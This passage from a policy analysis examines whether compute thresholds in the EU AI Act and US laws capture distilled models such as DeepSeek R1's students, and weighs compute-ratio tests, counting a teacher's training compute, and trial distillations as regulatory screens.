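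None of these American texts would cover R1's students. The 32B student's own compute, including pretraining, is about 3.5% of 10²⁶ FLOP, and counting the whole lineage would raise that only to about 7%. The missing clause could matter for students of larger models. If someone fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on text from a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the total under the current laws would still be about 3.5% of the threshold.

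### Should the teacher count?

Casper and colleagues call the omission of a teacher's training the "distillation loophole". They propose counting a developer's own teachers but exempting open resources. Their paper appeared before the final EU guidelines, and in it they say the Commission's draft counts teachers. But the draft's section on cumulative compute mentions generating synthetic data, not training the model that generates it. The final guidelines explicitly exclude that training.

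Their proposal would let regulators count a developer's own recent open releases, for example those from the six months before the new project began. Under that six-month window, the teacher's training would not have counted if DeepSeek had started distilling the public version of R1 into Qwen2.5-32B in August 2025, more than six months after releasing it. The ratio would then have fallen from around 100% to well under 1%.

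For closed teachers, Casper and colleagues would count what a developer buys, including queries to another company's model. The buyer usually doesn't know how much compute a query takes, but could estimate it from the price and the market value of compute. Casper and colleagues also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, partly because an auditor can check a bill even when the seller keeps its compute secret. They want developers to submit an itemised report that justifies every omission, so that the estimates can be checked.

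According to Casper and colleagues, 2024 guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of major AI companies, would let a developer train on a teacher's outputs without counting the compute used to train the teacher. Casper and colleagues take the opposite position, but they agree with the Forum about exempting open resources and allowing reasonable estimates. The Commission's position on the teacher's training now matches the Forum's.

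One objection to a broader count is that nobody can track the compute behind synthetic data. The AI Office conceded part of this in its draft. A developer that uses another company's model, or gets a dataset from a third party, may not know how much compute went into the data or how many outputs the supplier threw away. The AI Office responded by accepting reasonable estimates as long as the developer documents its method. The final guidelines call for estimates accurate to within 30%.

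An outsider would have difficulty estimating a teacher's sampling compute. DeepSeek has disclosed unusually detailed figures about R1, but estimates based on them still span a 56-fold range. DeepSeek could presumably make a much more precise estimate from its own records, as could any company that runs an open-weight teacher on its own chips.

The difficulty of estimating the teacher's training compute is a weaker reason for ignoring it. To apply the one-third rule to the 32B student, a regulator would need to know only whether training the teacher took more than about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining alone took nearly three times that, so even a poor estimate would have been good enough. A closed model's developer may publish nothing, but a regulator could often still tell whether the model's training compute was above or below such a threshold.

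### The 15% threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower threshold than the Commission's. They want US regulators to count fine-tuning compute toward a model's total only if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one run or several. They argue that counting all fine-tuning would be impractical because there is so much of it. Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone. The threshold should separate ordinary fine-tuning from disguised retraining that gives a model new capabilities.

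The 15% is a rounded-up 14.4%, which they calculate from the 2022 paper on DeepMind's Chinchilla model:

1. The standard deviation of the loss is about 1%.
2. To be 95% sure that a model has improved, one therefore needs to see its loss fall by about 2%.
3. If loss falls with compute raised to the power 0.15, a 2% fall requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, the same calculation gives 50%.

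These scaling laws also assume that a developer with more compute can build a larger model, whereas a fine-tuner usually has to keep the model's size fixed. Under the formula that Busbridge and colleagues fitted for ordinary training, a model with 1.82 billion parameters that has already trained on 36.4 billion tokens would lower its loss by only about 0.6% if it trained on 14.4% more tokens. Lowering the loss by 2% would take 66% more tokens.

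Even if the figure were correct, it would not answer the question Pistillo and Villalobos ask. An improvement can be real but too small for a researcher to detect reliably in a noisy measurement, and a 2% lower loss on general text does not show that a model has gained a new capability.

More importantly, a pretraining scaling law does not account for the fine-tuner's choice of data. The paper contains evidence that much smaller runs can matter. It charts test scores for three families of models fine-tuned with less than 10% of their original compute, and notes that fine-tuning can greatly affect capabilities, particularly on narrow tasks. A footnote quotes a report that one method drastically improved performance with 0.1% to 1% of pretraining compute.

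R1's students are a stronger counterexample. Their student-side ratios of 0.05% to 0.09% are less than 1/150 of the 15% threshold. Including sampling compute raises the 1.5B student's ratio to at most 11%. As with the EU's rule, the students would exceed the threshold only if DeepSeek-V3's pretraining counted, unless one accepts the implausibly high maximums for R1's other post-training. So 15% seems too low a threshold for more of the same pretraining and far too high for distillation.

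### Lower thresholds for distilled models

Pistillo and Villalobos do not rely on the 15% rule for distillation. They describe a developer that trains a large teacher, never releases it, and sells a student whose own compute is below the legal threshold. They suggest two ways to prevent this.

The first approach would regulate a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold, however little compute the student used. It resembles the clause New York abandoned, but without the $5 million condition. It would not cover R1's students, because R1's training, including DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, was below both the 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP thresholds.

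The second would lower the threshold tenfold for any distilled model, to 10²⁵ FLOP in the United States and 10²⁴ in the EU. The factor of ten is a rough summary of very different results. One distilled model in their survey used 50 times less compute, while in another comparison, the saving was 60%, or a factor of 2.5. For some of the others, they report only how much smaller the student was than its teacher, which doesn't measure the compute saved.

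The lower EU threshold would cover the 32B and 70B students but not the 1.5B student. Nearly all the compute in those totals comes from pretraining the starting models, so Qwen2.5-32B would exceed the threshold even after distillation on a few thousand useless traces, and a small model would stay below it however good its teacher was.

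## Does the compute-ratio test still make sense?

A different threshold won't help if the ratio measures the wrong thing, so the argument behind the ratio needs a closer look.

### Which step does distillation break?

According to the argument, fine-tuning adds little because a model's gain from training grows with the compute used, and fine-tuning uses a small fraction of the compute of pretraining. Pretraining would therefore set the capability ceiling.

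If only student-side compute counts, fine-tuning's share is small. The 32B student's run took 0.05% to 0.07% of its base model's pretraining compute. But the premise about gains is false by a wide margin. Qwen2.5-32B scores only one point higher than Qwen2.5-14B on AIME 2024 (4.5% against 3.4%), though it took more than twice as much pretraining compute if Alibaba trained both on the same 18 trillion tokens. Distillation raised the 32B model's score by 68 points, or by 59 over the instruct version, using less than a thousandth of its base model's pretraining compute.

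*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a formula that shows where such a gain belongs. It estimates a model's capability C as

C = k log F + b,

where F is training compute, k is the slope within a family of models that share a training recipe, and b is a level that depends on the recipe. Adding 0.07% to F hardly changes log F, so nearly all of a distilled student's gain has to appear in b. The paper leaves distilled models out of the data for this analysis, to get a cleaner relationship between compute and capability. That is reasonable for its purpose, but the compute-ratio test has to judge distilled models too.

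The argument still fails if the teacher's compute is counted. The 32B student's ratio rises to about 100%, which makes its gain look less surprising, but fine-tuning then no longer counts as using little compute. A defender can't use the small count to show that fine-tuning is minor and the large one to explain why it worked. The 1.5B student also showed that gains don't grow with the larger count.

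The last step also doesn't follow. Even if past fine-tuning runs had added little, that wouldn't establish a ceiling, which limits every possible run, including runs with teachers that do not exist yet. Some ceiling probably does exist, because the distillation scaling law implies a best possible loss for each model size. But that limit depends on the number of parameters and can't be inferred from the compute ratio.

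### One ratio, three questions

People use the compute ratio to answer at least three questions, and each requires counting compute differently. The table uses Qwen2.5-32B and the samples from R1's precursor as an example.

| Question | What to count | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| How capable can the base model become? | Its size and pretraining compute, compared with the best results from similar models | 32.5 billion parameters, 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
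| Where did the new ability come from? | Lineage compute | 3.3–3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| What does the improvement cost the person making it? | Student-side and sampling compute | 0.2–2.1 × 10²² FLOP |

For the question about the ceiling, the divisor of the ratio is more useful on its own. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of about 7,000 models, used only pretraining compute to predict how well fine-tuned models could score. They treat the result as a description of current methods, which a new kind of recipe could raise. In mathematics that has already happened. For models with 13 billion parameters, their estimate of the attainable score on the hardest level of MATH rises from 3% for the earliest models in their data to 94% for the latest. On MMLU-Pro, the knowledge-heavy test, it rises from 15% to 52%. (Some of this comes from better and longer pretraining, because the estimate holds size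 fixed and not compute.)

An answer to the ceiling question also has to state how many tokens the model may use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives an example in which a model matches the GPQA Diamond score of one trained with ten times as much compute. The model with less training compute needs 1.6 million tokens, while the other needs about 111,000. Beyond some point, extra tokens stop helping.

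Lineage compute is a historical measure. It shows that somebody carried out a second training run, about as large as Qwen2.5-32B's own pretraining, before the student could learn what it learned.

A developer who downloads a teacher's finished samples needs compute only to train the student, while one who has to generate the samples also needs compute for sampling. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A company in the position of MiniMax or Zhipu AI may be unable to train a leading teacher but well able to use one, so the smaller count, which leaves out the teacher's training, is the relevant one for its budget. If the improved model writes much longer answers, it also takes more compute to run. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) therefore counts both training and inference compute when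 it compares reasoning distillation with ordinary instruction tuning.

Mixing up these questions produces misleading numbers. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) reports that distilling an 8B model takes more than 2,000 times less compute than training an ordinary model of the same size. It compares 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining Qwen3-8B with 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for distilling into it. But the distilled model is built on a pretrained Qwen3 model, so its total training compute is slightly more than the ordinary model's. The 2,000-fold saving applies to someone who already has both the base model and the teacher.

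The figure is also rough. Wani and colleagues assume 750 tokens per sample, a seventh of the average DeepSeek reports for its R1 samples, and count all 685 billion of the teacher's parameters instead of the 37 billion active ones. Correcting both gives a factor of about 3,300.

### Would counting the teacher repair the test?

The most obvious repair is to replace fine-tuning compute with lineage compute, which also counts the compute used to train the teacher. This shows where the student's ability came from, but it does not give an upper bound, because the teacher has already been trained. Once R1 existed, a developer could use its outputs to improve another base model for a few thousand dollars. A lineage ratio of 100% therefore does not mean that anyone has to use that much compute again to repeat or exceed the gain.

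No known formula converts a teacher's compute into a student's gain, either. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) studied auxiliary models, which help to train another model, in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. They conclude that even complete records of the auxiliary models' training would not show how much of that compute to credit to the final model.

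One proposal is to count a computation only if it updates the final model's weights or produces inputs that depend on that model's current state. The teacher's work then counts in on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores the student's own attempts, but not in ordinary distillation, where it produces text that any student could use. This rule is clear, but it leaves out the teacher's work in the method that often takes more compute, ordinary distillation.

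The other fix is to count student-side and sampling compute, which at least measures what the fine-tuner uses. Four cases illustrate both counts.

**A thousand samples from a high-compute teacher.** In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental for 59,029 questions. They kept 1,000, chosen for quality, difficulty and variety, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them in 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. At a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, the fine-tuning used at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.0007% of pretraining compute. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%.

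The choice of questions mattered more than the amount of compute. A thousand traces picked at random gave 36.7%, and a thousand picked only for variety gave no gain. Training on all 59,000 took 394 chip-hours instead of 7 and gave 53.3%, one problem more than the selected thousand. Google has not published the teacher's training compute. For the same student, the lineage ratio would be nearly 300% if the teacher used 10²⁵ FLOP and nearly 3,000% if it used 10²⁶.

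Suppose two equally able teachers write equally good traces, but one was trained with a tenth of the compute. Their students will be equally good, but that teacher's student will have about a tenth of the lineage ratio. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that imply that the training compute needed for a given level of capability halves every six to eight months. At that rate, training an equally able teacher takes a tenth of the compute after 20 to 27 months.

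MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a much faster fall between 2023 and 2025, of 16 to 60 times a year, which would shorten the wait to seven to ten months. The author's 80% interval for the next year's fall is wide, from 2 to 200 times. The analysis also relies on Epoch AI's compute estimates, which leave out synthetic data, so it may understate the compute behind some models by omitting what their teachers used.

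If people had written DeepSeek's samples word for word, the same training run would have produced the same student, but the lineage ratio would have been less than 0.1% instead of about 100%. The ratio would fall because, as Casper and colleagues point out, human-written data is expensive but takes no compute.

This is only a thought experiment, because text that people write tends to be different. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, asked former competition mathematicians to solve 50 problems and record their thinking in detail, then had them revise the solutions three times. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the results, on a reasoning model's traces for the same problems, and on many solutions from an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The scores are averages over 64 attempts at 256 recent competition problems:

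| Training data for Qwen2.5-32B | Samples | Average tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (20 of the reasoning model's traces in the prompt) | – | – | 5.4 |
| People's solutions, four versions | 50 | 2,679–3,171 | 3.9–5.5 |
| People's solutions, edited by an ordinary model | 50 | 1,367–2,591 | 7.8–10.0 |
| Ordinary model's solutions, five versions | 2,499–4,953 | 1,162–1,406 | 11.1–12.4 |
| Reasoning model's traces | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3 |

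The human solutions were nearly as long as the reasoning model's traces, so length alone doesn't explain their poor results. Du and colleagues suspect that people tend to write up a solution after finding it, whereas a reasoning model's trace records the search. They still think carefully prepared human solutions could work. Compute doesn't explain the scores either. Every run lasted 50 steps, with up to 1,024 samples per step, so the runs on the ordinary model's solutions processed about seven or eight times as many tokens as the run on the reasoning model's traces.

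**A weak teacher with high training compute.** Wani and colleagues quote an estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training GPT-4o, about 11 times the pretraining compute of Qwen2.5-32B. GPT-4o solves only 9.3% of AIME 2024 problems. Training Qwen2.5-32B on GPT-4o's answers would probably improve its competition mathematics much less than training on R1's did, but the lineage ratio would be more than ten times as high.

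| Case, with Qwen2.5-32B as the student | Student-side and sampling | Lineage | Gain on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand Gemini traces | 0.0007%, plus sampling | Nearly 300% if the teacher took 10²⁵ FLOP | 23 points |
| R1's precursor | 0.06–0.6% | About 100% | 68 points |
| An equal teacher at a tenth of the cost | 0.06–0.6% | About 10% | 68 points |
| The same text written by people | 0.05–0.07% | 0.05–0.07% | 68 points |
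| GPT-4o | Similar to R1's precursor | About 1,100% | Probably small |

Neither compute count tracks the student's gain. The student's new weights depend on its old weights, the text and the training method. The compute used to produce the text affects the student only through what the text contains.

### Measuring the limit with a trial distillation

An assessor could skip counting compute, fine-tune the base model on the best available teacher's outputs and test the result. This would measure the gain correctly in all the cases above. A developer that has just pretrained a model would also have enough compute to do it, since NVIDIA's fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B on R1-0528's outputs took an estimated 0.1% to 0.8% of the pretraining compute.

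The trial needs to be large enough, though. When Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on fifty traces, it did not outperform their baseline, an ordinary maths model, and they concluded that it had not learned to reason at length. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples were enough for the same base model. The assessor should also try several teachers, because the strongest model is not always the best teacher.

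A student model can score well on one test and still lack other abilities its teacher has. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) calls distillation a "lossy projection" of the teacher and recommends that developers publish a statement of what the student failed to keep. When an assessor runs a distillation trial, a low score may mean only that the samples did not cover the skill being tested. For example, a trial with mathematics traces would show little about how much biology the base model could learn.

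The result is therefore a lower bound on the ceiling and depends on the teachers used. Qwen2.5-32B would have scored about 50% on AIME 2025 in a trial in January 2025 and 84% in one in July. A developer with a stronger unreleased model could use it as the teacher and anticipate some of the later gains. Beyond that, the assessor can only repeat the trial as teachers improve, and by then it may be too late to withhold the weights.

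### Leaving out stronger teachers

A defender could keep the test but apply it only to fine-tuning without a stronger teacher. R1's students would then no longer be counterexamples. But human authors can also supply skills that the base model lacks, so the restriction must exclude any text containing such skills. It should also exclude stronger models that grade answers or invent training problems, since these bring in outside ability too. The test would then apply mostly to RL on the model's own attempts, with fixed rules to check the answers.

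For that kind of training, the test is at least coherent, because the count doesn't leave out a large training run. But it is of little use for assessing an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can choose any teacher.

The restricted test may also be wrong. In a joint article, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind argue that reasoning training improves models much more per FLOP than further pretraining does. They compare GPT-4o with o1, which they believe OpenAI built from GPT-4o using less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of MATH. They say that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

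Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the size of this advantage. It fits a curve to the scores of models with different amounts of pretraining and finds that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute, so each FLOP of it was equivalent to at least (9 − 1)/0.2 = 40 FLOP of pretraining.

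Some of that comes from o1's longer answers. Epoch AI compared two Claude models and attributed about half of the improvement, on a multiplicative scale, to longer thinking at the time of use. If the same split holds for o1, training accounts for a factor of three, and each FLOP had the effect of at least ten. The rate also varies by task, and about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

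OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained o1, so a teacher model may have contributed. R1-Zero, which the joint article also cites, is a cleaner case. The corrected figure for its RL's share of compute, about 0.2%, makes the article's point much stronger. The premise that gains grow in proportion to compute therefore fails for RL as well.

A defender of the test can reply that these gains draw on ability the base model already had. The joint article itself says that reasoning training depends on a strong pretrained model, and Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their thousand traces only activated reasoning learned in pretraining. The pass@k studies partly support this reply, at least for RL on mathematics.

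However, with this reply, the case for a ceiling depends on what the base model can do in hundreds of attempts rather than on the compute ratio. R1-Zero's ratio would have been just as small if RL had taught it something entirely new. A small amount of data is better evidence for latent ability than a small ratio. Du and colleagues' twenty traces came to about 70,000 tokens, which can't contain much new mathematics. DeepSeek's samples came to 4.3 billion tokens, about as much text as tens of thousands of books, and the ratio was still below 0.1%.

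### The ratio as a rough screen

Most defenders of compute thresholds make a more modest claim. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use training compute only as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look, and to base decisions about safeguards on tests of those models. Developers can estimate compute before training starts and outsiders can check it, while better measures, such as capability evaluations, usually come later and cost more. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind add in their joint article that the most advanced capabilities will probably continue to appear first in the models with the most compute.

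Writers in 2026 still broadly accept this, but with growing reservations. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls compute thresholds a useful pre-screen, but not a way to govern what happens after training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, the reuse of existing models and cheap fine-tuning among the developments that weaken these thresholds. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), thresholds work only if training advanced models requires large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold remain harmless. Distillation threatens the second condition once a capable enough teacher is available.

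These arguments are about a model's total compute, and they support a ratio test in only one direction. A developer that spends a third of the original compute on fine-tuning has probably changed the model substantially, so a high ratio is a good reason to investigate, but a low ratio is a poor reason not to. Most fine-tuning runs are small and change little, so an assessor who ignores all the small runs will usually be right, but will miss all the models distilled from R1.

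A lower cut-off would not fix this. Training on the thousand Gemini traces raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score by 23 points at a ratio of at most 0.0007%. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 17,000 R1 traces, at a ratio of about 0.0005%, did not improve its AIME 2024 score. Any cut-off low enough to catch the Gemini run would also catch a vast number of ordinary fine-tunes.

Asking where the training data came from would be more useful than measuring the run more precisely. Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. A distilled student would often stand out in such a comparison, so a mismatch between compute and performance can be a warning sign of distillation. The comparison requires a reliable estimate of normal performance, and the boundaries that Zhang and colleagues fitted are the best candidate. On most of their benchmarks,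 the boundaries held for models released up to March 2026.

That stability may be partly due to how the study tested the models. It estimates that a base model pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOP can reach 42% on GPQA, whereas NVIDIA's 7B student scores 61% on GPQA Diamond with less pretraining compute. The tests differ, since Diamond is a selected part of GPQA. The study also follows the procedure of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that scores multiple-choice questions by the probability a model gives to each option. The model therefore writes no reasoning before it answers. The boundary moved on the two benchmarks where models write out their answers, mathematics and instruction-following, so a screen built on the stable benchmarks could miss much of what distillation adds.
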